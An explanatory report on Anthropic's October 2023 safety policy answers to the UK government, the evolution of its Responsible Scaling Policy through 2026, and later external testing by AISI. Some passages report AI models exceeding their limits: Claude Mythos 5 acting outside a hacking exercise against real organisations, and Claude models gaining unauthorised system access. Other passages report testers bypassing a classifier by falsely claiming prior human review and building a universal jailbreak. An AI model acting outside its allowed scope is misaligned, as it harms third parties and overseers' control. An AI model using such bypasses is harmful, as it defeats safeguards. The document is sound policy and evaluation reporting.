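# Anthropic's safety policy submission to the UK AI Safety Summit (October 2023)

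## What did the UK government ask for, and how did Anthropic reply?

The UK government asked several leading AI developers for information about their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The AI company Anthropic was not legally required to reply, but in October it sent the government nine answers, which it also published on its website.

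Anthropic was an American public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside its duties to shareholders. BusinessCloud reported that it was founded in 2021. Its main product was Claude, an AI assistant that could then produce only text, and its newest model was Claude 2. *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*, the web page that introduces Anthropic's nine answers, describes safety research and model security as important parts of the company's mission.

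The summit concerned frontier AI, the government's term for general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, listed five objectives for the meeting in a written statement to Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Most were about cooperation between countries and shared research, but one was to discuss "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take to increase frontier AI safety". The request to the companies was meant to inform that discussion.

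### The sequence of events

The request had an American precedent. On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The US administration had consulted twenty other governments about the commitments, including the UK's.

On 4 September the UK government opened formal talks about the summit with other countries and frontier AI companies. Later accounts date Donelan's request to the companies to the same month but do not give the day, so it is unclear whether the request came before Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September. The RSP is a plan for tightening Anthropic's safeguards as its models become more capable. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the first of its nine answers, Anthropic attributed the policy to its own view that such protocols are key to managing risk, and did not present it as a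 response to the government.

Anthropic's letter to the government is dated 5 October. OpenAI (2023) dated its reply 26 October, the day the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI) to examine and test new models. The replies appeared together on 27 October. The same day, the UK government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a long paper that sets out possible safety practices in nine areas. The summit opened on 1 November.

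Anthropic wrote its letter three weeks before this guidance came out. It must have had at least a list of headings, because the titles of its nine answers match the government's almost word for word. Microsoft, which called the exercise the "AI Safety Policies Request", also wrote that the government had asked about nine areas. It is not known whether the companies had seen a draft of the guidance too, but some may have, because the government worked with companies, academics and civil society groups while writing it.

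Anthropic may have written its submission without the full text of the guidance, or at least without using it. In the guidance, "data input controls and audits" covers the data on which companies train their models, but Anthropic's answer under that heading is about how long it keeps users' conversations. A company with the full text would probably not have made that mistake, though this is thin evidence. Whether Anthropic had the text matters for judging the submission fairly, because outside reviewers later marked it against the guidance's detailed wording.

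### The nine areas

The government's nine headings need some translation. In plain terms they cover the following:

1. **Responsible capability scaling:** setting risk thresholds in advance, tying specific safeguards to each, and preparing to pause if the safeguards are not ready.
2. **Model evaluations and red teaming:** testing models for dangerous abilities and other faults, partly with outside evaluators. Red teaming means testing a model by acting as an adversary who tries to make it cause harm.
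3. **Model reporting and information sharing:** telling governments, other developers and the public about models and their risks. One common form is the model card, a public document that describes a model's purpose, limits, training and test results.
4. **Security controls including securing model weights:** protecting AI systems against theft and leaks. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model.
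5. **Reporting structure for vulnerabilities:** giving outsiders a way to report flaws, much as software companies pay "bug bounties" to people who find security holes.
6. **Identifiers of AI-generated material:** using watermarks or similar techniques to show that AI made or altered a piece of content.
7. **Prioritising research on risks posed by AI:** studying the dangers of frontier models, building tools against them and sharing the findings.
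8. **Preventing and monitoring model misuse:** watching for harmful use of a model after release, limiting it, and planning for the worst cases.
9. **Data input controls and audits:** checking training data for material likely to give a model dangerous abilities, and removing it.

The government linked six of these areas to commitments that companies had already made in July: evaluations and red teaming, reporting, security, vulnerabilities, identifiers and research. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) sets out those commitments in eight pledges. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, with independent experts doing some of the testing, and to share information about risks with governments, researchers and each other. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights and to help third parties find and report vulnerabilities.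 They also agreed to develop ways of telling users when content is AI-generated, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy. The UK list covers the two pledges on sharing and publishing information in one area, and has no area for the eighth pledge, to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

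The American commitments also covered a narrower set of models. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien note that the full text defines frontier models as those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This excluded all models already on the market. The UK definition also includes models that only match the best available, so a company answering the British request had to account for existing systems too.

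The government added responsible capability scaling, misuse monitoring and data controls to the July list. It added the last two because it thought managing the risks would probably take more than the companies had so far promised. Capability scaling had a larger role, as a framework that draws on the practices in the other areas. A company following the guidance in full would assess a model's risks both before developing it and before releasing it. It would define its thresholds precisely enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed one, and set them conservatively to avoid overshooting. It would inform the authorities when a model reached a threshold and again before deployment, and let outsiders verify that it was keeping to its policy.

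Other parts of the guidance are also much more demanding than their headings suggest. The government proposed that companies give outside testers enough time to evaluate a model, access to versions without its safety features, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further to change its behaviour). It also proposed that companies report a planned model to the authorities before training starts, including how much computing power they expect to use and their evidence that the training run is safe enough to go ahead. The White House's summary of the July pledges contains nothing so specific.

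Critics of the list objected mainly to what it left out. Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Soares found most of the nine requests reasonable but thought the absence of independent risk assessments glaring. The guidance does provide for outside evaluators to test particular models, but Soares also wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company imposes on the public and help decide whether it should be allowed to continue. Soares also disliked the wording of the research heading. The phrase "identify and address" emerging risks implies that developers can fix problems as they arise, but Soares thought the whole current approach to building AI would probably prove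 unsafe.

### The standing of the guidance

The guidance had no legal force. The UK government wrote that the paper "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted" and said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of practices. It offered the paper as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, and said they would be best placed to decide what applied to them. It also warned that some of the practices might prove technically infeasible or undesirable.

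The government also described the paper as a guide to "what good policy might look like" for people reading the companies' replies, which made it easy to use as a standard for judging the companies. Within days, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, broke the guidance down into 42 practices and scored each company on all of them. The review was published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) in Cambridge. Its term "best practice" was stronger than the government's own terms, "emerging processes" and "promising ideas".

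### The form of the reply

The UK government gave two different counts of the companies involved. Its press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, listed six: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The list of replies that the government published alongside *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* adds a seventh, Inflection, an AI start-up that MIRI described on 31 October as "a late addition to the list". These seven are the same companies that had made the White House commitments in July, counting DeepMind as part of Google. The LCFI review and MIRI's ranking both leave out Inflection, so comparisons of the replies usually cover six companies.

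Anthropic's submission consists of nine web pages linked from an index page. The text seems to have begun as one continuous letter, since one page refers to something "earlier in this document" that is now on another page. The LCFI reviewers said the split made the reply harder to analyse. Microsoft sent a single long document and noted at the start of each section which of its July commitments that section related to. Anthropic mentioned the White House commitments in only two of its nine answers, those on red teaming and vulnerabilities.

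The answers vary greatly in length, and the more important subjects do not always get the longer answers. The longest, Anthropic's *Identifiers of AI-generated material*, runs to roughly 600 words, although Claude could not then produce images, audio or video, for which watermarks are most practical. The answers on capability scaling and user data are also fairly long, while those on model reporting, research and misuse are a single paragraph each. The shortest, Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights*, covers the theft of models, one of the more serious dangers on the government's list, in under a hundred words and refers the reader to a blog post for the company's practices. The short answer does not show that Anthropic was doing little about security, but an official who wanted to know what it did had to look outside the submission.

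The government asked the companies for information and encouraged them to publish it, but nothing obliged Anthropic or the others to give fuller answers, and there was no penalty for thin ones. The government also gave no verdict on the answers. Its *Policy Updates* page on the summit website listed nine links for each company, one per area, without scores or comments. Matthew Gray, who read the policies closely for MIRI's review, found little to evaluate unless a company disputed the questions or gave a plainly bad answer. For example, one company offered at most $15,000 for a reported vulnerability and another $20,000, but Gray doubted that the difference was informative. He thought a meaningful judgement would have to draw on the companies' track records and their other statements.

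Donelan called the publication "the start of the conversation", and the government expected AISI to continue it through research and testing. At the summit, the 28 countries represented issued the Bletchley Declaration, a broad statement on the opportunities and risks of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke there about the RSP. Three days after the summit closed, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) that it hoped the policy would guide other developers and serve as a prototype for regulation, "though crucially, not as an alternative to regulation".

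## What did Anthropic promise about scaling, and how firm was the promise?

In the first of its nine answers, Anthropic told the UK government that it had committed to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind. The commitment came from the RSP and stood for more than two years, until Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026.

### The first answer

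The RSP deals only with catastrophic risks, where a model could directly cause large-scale devastation. Anthropic expected such harm to come either from people misusing a model, for example to build bioweapons, or from a model acting on its own against its designers' intentions. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level requires stricter safeguards than the one below.

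- **ASL-1:** The model poses no meaningful catastrophic risk. Anthropic's examples were a language model from 2018 and a system that only plays chess.
- **ASL-2:** The model shows early signs of dangerous abilities. It might give instructions for building a bioweapon, but too unreliably to be useful, or without adding anything to what a search engine provides. Anthropic placed Claude and other current language models here.
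- **ASL-3:** The model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or it shows a low level of autonomy.
- **ASL-4 and above:** Anthropic had not defined these levels, because it thought them too far from present systems.

In a footnote, Anthropic explains that "scaling" includes gains from better algorithms as well as from more computing power. Without this definition, Anthropic could have made a much more capable model with the same computing power and argued that the promise did not apply.

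Anthropic also argued that the policy would give companies a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because a company that paused could resume work on more powerful models once its safeguards were ready. It hoped that if other developers adopted similar policies, they would compete on safety in a "race to the top". The answer does not discuss what Anthropic would do if it paused and its competitors did not, a possibility that became its main reason for dropping the promise in 2026.

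### What the full policy required

In the policy itself, Anthropic (2023) described a catastrophe as roughly thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without the model. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made deliberate catastrophes substantially more likely, for instance by lowering the cost of an attack, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic counted success on half of a list of test tasks as showing those early signs. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not keep it out of ASL-3, because someone who stole the model could remove that training cheaply.

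Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. The tests were supposed to give a warning with a sixfold safety margin. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning at about 100. If Anthropic tested the model at 99 units and found nothing, it would test again at 396, still well short of 600. The scheme works only if Anthropic can tell how far a test result is from the danger point.

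Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them, and that states could do so only at significant expense. It also had to define ASL-4 and design tests for it. Before Anthropic deployed the model, even internally, world-class experts had to try and fail to get seriously useful help from it with a catastrophic attack. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each subject. It also had to monitor use automatically, keep records for at least 30 days and promptly fix any flaw that could lead to catastrophe.

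Here is how the rules would have applied to a model that triggered an ASL-3 bioweapons test halfway through training. If ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic would activate it and carry on, provided it had also defined ASL-4. If security was not ready, it would stop training and investigate. What happened next depended on the findings:

- **The test was too sensitive, and the model was not close to ASL-3.** Anthropic would design new tests, amend the policy with the board's approval and resume training.
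- **The model was close to ASL-3.** Training would stay paused until the ASL-3 security measures were in place.
- **The model had already passed ASL-3.** Anthropic would lock down the weights at once. Senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them, and the company would investigate why its tests had given no warning.

Anthropic would make all these decisions itself. It had to share test results with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company, but it did not have to tell a government or let an outsider check the results.

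### How the policy compared with the guidance

The government's guidance contains 27 detailed practices for responsible capability scaling. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compared the RSP with the seven practices they considered most important for preventing catastrophe.

| Practice | The 2023 RSP | IAPS's judgement |
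|---|---|---|
| Assess risks rigorously | Tests of current abilities and forecasts of future ones | A powerful combination, though tests can understate a model's abilities |
| Monitor models during development and after release | Regular tests in training, automated detection of misuse afterwards | Fairly strong in training, limited after release |
| Define risk thresholds | ASL-3 defined, ASL-4 only sketched | Too vague to verify |
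| Proceed only if safeguards are in place | Specific safeguards required at ASL-3 | A strength |
| Tell the authorities when a model crosses a threshold | No general commitment | A gap |
| Prepare to pause | Plans and finances to support a pause | A strength |
| Let outsiders verify compliance | External audits suggested for ASL-4 | Should begin at ASL-3 |

The vague thresholds were probably the policy's most serious weakness, because everything else in it depended on them. The guidance called for thresholds that observers would agree on, but experts could easily disagree about whether a model "substantially" increased the risk of misuse. The autonomy threshold was much clearer, since anyone with the test results could count the tasks. However, Anderson-Samways and colleagues noted that a score on those tasks is hard to convert into a level of danger to society.

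IAPS suggested borrowing numerical limits from other hazardous industries. In a survey it cited, the maximum tolerated frequency of accidents that kill at least 1,000 people ranged from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. Anthropic's early sketch of ASL-4 included models that had become the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. IAPS estimated that this sketch would allow a risk about 100 times higher than the most lenient of these limits. The comparison is a useful warning that Anthropic's thresholds may have been too high. But probably no one could have measured such small probabilities for an AI model in 2024, so numerical limits might not have made the policy easier to verify. IAPS called its figures tentative and thought a government or industry body should eventually set the standard.

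The only provision IAPS found for notifying governments concerned an extreme emergency. Anthropic might substantially loosen its own restrictions, after consulting governments, if, for example, a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Outside experts helped design some of the tests, but Anthropic did not commit to having outsiders verify the results. These gaps would have been easier to fix than the vague thresholds, because fixing them required no new science.

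### Was it a promise to pause?

Some AI safety researchers doubted that Anthropic had promised a pause. One critic, Oliver Habryka, argued that the policy gave no real conditions for stopping, only security measures that Anthropic would take before continuing and was confident it could take. Other critics argued that Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 but not to make the definition demanding, so it could in principle have published a weak one and carried on.

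Defenders of the policy replied that a conditional pause is supposed to work this way. A company that prepares its safeguards early never has to stop, so it has a reason to prepare. They accepted that the ASL-4 section only promised to supply rules later, but thought nobody could yet see far enough ahead to write them in detail. Forecasters were also less sure than Habryka that Anthropic would meet its conditions in time. A prediction market gave a 35% chance that Anthropic's security commitments would force a pause of at least a month, which persuaded one of the critics that the promise might be firmer than it looked.

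The critics were more convincing about training than about release. Anthropic had listed the security measures it needed before training an ASL-3 model and had already started on them. However, it could release the model only if experts tried to misuse it and failed. Amodei told the summit that meeting this condition would take research breakthroughs. In the policy, Anthropic described its ASL-3 commitments as "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two.

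The critics also thought the policy put the burden of proof in the wrong place. It let Anthropic keep scaling until tests showed danger, whereas companies in other high-risk industries usually have to show that a product is safe first. Soares wanted developers to stop by default and name the conditions that would force them to continue. At least one defender agreed that this would probably be safer, but pointed out that researchers might need more capable models to produce evidence of safety. Anthropic itself expected to need positive evidence of safety at higher levels, but admitted that this was generally impossible to produce in 2023.

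Amodei's summit speech explains why Anthropic chose this approach. He said AI's general improvement was predictable, but nobody could tell when a model would acquire a particular dangerous skill. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might suddenly have a rocket boost. Anthropic therefore wanted to test models frequently and decide beforehand how to respond to each result. The policy was also meant to change how the company worked. If a team missed a safety deadline, Anthropic might be unable to train or sell its next model, so teams such as security had to hire quickly. Amodei hoped governments would turn the best parts of such policies into proper testing and auditing regimes.

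Anthropic could change the policy with only its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as it published the new text before the change took effect. Neither side of the debate paid much attention to this simpler weakness.

### Revisions before February 2026

The first major revision took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still included "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But the company loosened many of the details. It now had to run full tests every six months instead of every three, and it dropped the sixfold margin. Early signs of autonomous replication would now lead to further investigation instead of automatically requiring ASL-3 safeguards. The policy also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

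At the same time, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully complied with the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict it with confidence. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. The late tests hardly mattered, but the missing margin was more serious, because without it the schedule gave no assurance that a warning would come in time.

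In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels, and promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It did add some thresholds beyond ASL-3, including one for models that could help a state's weapons programme, so it partly kept its original promise.

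Two months later, in May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It later said that it had done so as a precaution, without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had met the standard at reasonable cost, and that the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It did not mention a pause. Both sides of the 2023 debate could find some support in this outcome, since Anthropic had met its conditions without stopping, as the critics predicted, and had done so by building stronger safeguards, as the defenders hoped.

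### The end of the commitment

The third version took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. It gave several reasons:

- **Competition:** If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.
- **Unclear thresholds:** Anthropic had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but this did not show that the risk was high, and slower studies were out of date by the time they finished.
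- **Politics:** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to economic growth and competitiveness.
- **Feasibility:** One company might be unable to meet the requirements for higher levels. A RAND report described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

The second reason largely confirms IAPS's criticism. The first is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 and instead wrote that dangerous models from other companies would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the company justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk that others already create. The company must explain this reasoning publicly, and the board and the Trust must approve if the argument plays a major role. Anthropic also acknowledged that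 it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead without strong safeguards.

Anthropic wrote that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Critics of the ASL-4 promise had feared something close to such a definition in 2023. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than weakening it through a definition, but it still left the public without it.

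Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, but in 2023 it said it expected most changes to be incremental, and the only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency. People who relied on the original text therefore had good reason to expect more.

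In place of the promise, Anthropic introduced public safety goals, which it grades itself, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. The latest known version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It still commits Anthropic to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
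- **All its relevant competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will wait until it at least matches their precautions.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It can still pause in other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

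Anthropic used that freedom in November 2026. In an essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The 2023 promise would have required much the same, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented these measures as voluntary. He still considered stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

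Anthropic also delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the general direction but estimated that this delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks the model of AI progress used for this estimate slightly understates the effect.

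## What did the other eight answers say, and do they still hold?

In its other eight answers, Anthropic mostly described what it was already doing. Its two clearest promises were to publish a model card with every new model and not to train on users' conversations without permission, apart from conversations flagged for a safety review. It has kept publishing the cards, but in August 2025 it changed its terms so that it could train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out.

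### Red teaming and model evaluations

The UK government suggested testing models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to build weapons, and for a tendency to act against the wishes of their users and developers. It also suggested that companies check for social harms, such as discrimination, and for weak security. Testing would start before training and continue after release. Outside evaluation would matter most before release, and the evaluators could discuss most of their results.

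Anthropic listed three outside checks in *Red teaming and model evaluations*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had tested whether Anthropic's models could gather resources, copy themselves and become hard to shut down. Stanford University's benchmarking project, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), had also evaluated the models. An unnamed contractor had looked for misuses relevant to national security.

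All of these checks had already happened. Anthropic did not say how much time or access the testers had, or what they found, and it did not promise to invite them back. The RSP's testing schedule filled part of this gap, but only for catastrophic risks. Anthropic said more about the limits of testing, stressing how hard it is to build reliable evaluations. It argued that democratic governments should do more, starting with better funding for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

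Anthropic has since worked with more outside testers. Its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments that was last updated in July 2026, lists AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, AISI's American counterpart), and METR, a non-profit that grew out of ARC's evaluation team.

### Model reporting and information sharing

The government wanted companies to keep the authorities informed throughout a model's development. Besides the report before training, companies would share test results during training, including any unexpected dangerous abilities. They would publish a summary of the risks at release, and report safety incidents and near misses to the authorities.

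Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing* covered only model cards. The company promised to release one with every future model and pointed to the Claude 2 card as an example. It wrote nothing about reporting to governments before or during training. The UK government conceded that countries were still working out which authorities should receive such reports, but Anthropic could at least have said whether it was willing to make them.

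Anthropic appears to have kept its promise on model cards. It says it publishes a model card, a "system card" (its name for a longer version) or an addendum with each new model family. Anthropic never specified how much a card had to contain, so it could have kept the promise while publishing much less. For example, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of its most capable model at the time, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

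Reporting to governments is now partly a legal requirement. To comply with California's SB 53 and other rules, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 that covers its response to safety incidents. In October 2026 a US government task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

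### The AI Security Institute's access to Claude

Anthropic did not promise the UK government early access to its models in any of the nine answers. It later voluntarily gave a good deal of access to the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested the classifiers that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic released those models. The institutes received versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and the classifiers' live scores. This access closely matches the government's proposal that testers see models without safety features.

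With this access, testers found that they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response. Outsiders with ordinary access would probably have found such flaws more slowly.

AISI continued to test Anthropic's models in 2026. In April it received Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too capable for general release. In May it reported that a newer version had become the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts at one attack and three of ten at the other.

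In a later test, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The 2023 guidance included a warning that outside testing might lead to stolen or leaked models, but it did not cover the risk that a model might act outside the test.

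Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give it to AISI for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) described this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release just the week before.

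Later that month Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Opus 5.5 as well. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". This policy may also explain the case of Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic gave no public reason at the time.

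In October the US government reportedly dropped the request. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, has a section on testing by AISI. AISI therefore probably had pre-release access again.

Anthropic made no promise on this point in the submission, so it did not break one by withholding Mythos 5.1. Some critics thought the lack of a promise was the problem. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, argued that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The events of September at least partly support him, since AISI lost access when two governments' wishes apparently conflicted.

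### Security

The government listed eight groups of security practices, including checks on suppliers, plans for responding to attacks, constant monitoring and the vetting of staff who might steal a model. Anthropic's answer relied on Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), a blog post from July in which the company recommended two main measures:

- **Two-party control:** No employee has permanent access to the critical systems. Anyone who needs access must ask a colleague, give a business reason and accept a time limit. Anthropic wanted this rule to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models.
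- **Secure development standards:** Developers follow two existing software standards, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and the Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Together these create a chain of custody, so that anyone checking a deployed model can trace it back to the company that made it.

Anthropic wrote that it "is implementing" these measures but gave no completion date. It also suggested that governments could require AI companies and cloud providers seeking public contracts to adopt them. The post was more informative than the submission but contained little about several subjects in the guidance, such as staff vetting and incident response.

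By July 2026 Anthropic was saying that it protected its models with two-party controls, multifactor authentication and checks on each user's access, and that independent assessors reviewed its security. The Transparency Hub does not mention either of the two software standards, so it is unclear whether Anthropic finished adopting them.

The 2023 post dealt with people stealing or misusing models. Since then, models have themselves become a security problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Controls on employees' access to model weights would not necessarily prevent such incidents.

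### Vulnerabilities

The government wanted companies to publicise how outsiders could report flaws, including jailbreaks, leaks of private data, bias and behaviour that users did not intend. It also suggested rules for deciding whom to tell about a flaw, since disclosing it could help attackers if the developer couldn't fix it quickly.

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* deals almost entirely with disclosure between AI developers. The company wanted developers to tell each other about serious risks and how to reduce them, much as software firms do with security holes. It was already testing such a process with other laboratories. This answered part of the government's request, but it did not tell members of the public where to report a problem such as a way to make Claude give dangerous advice.

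Anthropic committed to experimenting with disclosure processes and sharing the lessons with governments and other laboratories. It set no deadline and did not say what it would publish, so it is hard to tell whether it kept this promise. It is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which companies share information about risks. In 2026 the Forum announced plans to share information with a wider range of outside organisations. Anthropic does not say on the Transparency Hub what became of the 2023 pilot.

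Anthropic has since set up the kind of public channels the government had in mind: a form for reporting security flaws, an email address for jailbreaks and other safety problems, and bug bounty programmes run through HackerOne. Some of the bounties are for finding ways around its classifiers. Anthropic's current practice is much closer to the guidance than its answer was.

### AI-generated material

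The government asked companies to research ways of identifying AI-generated content, including searchable databases of their models' output and watermarks that survive editing. It accepted that text was especially difficult to mark and that every existing method could be evaded.

Anthropic made no commitment to watermark Claude's text. It pointed out that there were no industry standards, and asked governments, companies, academics and civil society to agree on them first. It thought watermarking might be "possibly intractable" for texts below a certain length. It generally deleted users' data within 30 or 90 days to protect their privacy, so it would have been difficult to keep a lasting database of Claude's full answers. The company's rules forbade users to pass off Claude's output as human work.

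Anthropic changed course because of European law. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content, with a transition period for older models. Anthropic signed the related code of practice in July and announced its watermark on 14 August in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region.

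Claude writes one word at a time, and often more than one word would fit. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, either "overcast" or "grey" would do. Normally a random number determines the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can work out which words the key would have produced and compare them with the text. A match over many words makes it likely that Claude was involved.

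This is why Anthropic's doubts about short texts were reasonable. A short passage contains few choices, so even a good match could be a coincidence. The same applies to factual statements and code, where often only one word or symbol is correct, and to human writing that Claude has only proofread. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still warns that detection may fail on very short passages and on text that someone has heavily edited, paraphrased or translated.

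But for longer texts, the technical obstacle was smaller than the 2023 answer might suggest. Anthropic uses a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed the underlying approach in 2022. The EU later set the common requirements that Anthropic had said were missing.

By December 2026 Anthropic had added text watermarks to 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. So far, only certain organisations can check text for the mark, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers. Claude also attaches a signed label to supported image files, which anyone can check with a free tool, but taking a screenshot removes the label.

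### Research

Besides research on the dangers themselves, the government wanted companies to work with outside researchers on effects such as job losses and misinformation. It also asked companies to choose those researchers fairly, without excluding potential critics.

Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes the company's research efforts but contains no promises. Anthropic had given selected outside safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it sold the model commercially. It named six internal teams working on subjects such as alignment, security and social effects. A former UK government official was also starting a team to test for threats to national security. Anthropic did not explain how it chose the outside researchers or how many had access.

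The outside access continues, and Anthropic now offers researchers free use of Claude. Its work on employment has grown most visibly. Since February 2025 it has published six editions of its Economic Index, a study of how people use AI at work based on millions of anonymised conversations, and released the underlying dataset. In June 2026 it announced a $200 million fund for research on policies to manage AI's economic effects.

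### Misuse

Besides monitoring, the government proposed filters on requests and answers, and limits on suspicious users. It suggested that companies reserve riskier forms of access for customers whose identity they had checked, and that they prepare to withdraw a model quickly in an emergency.

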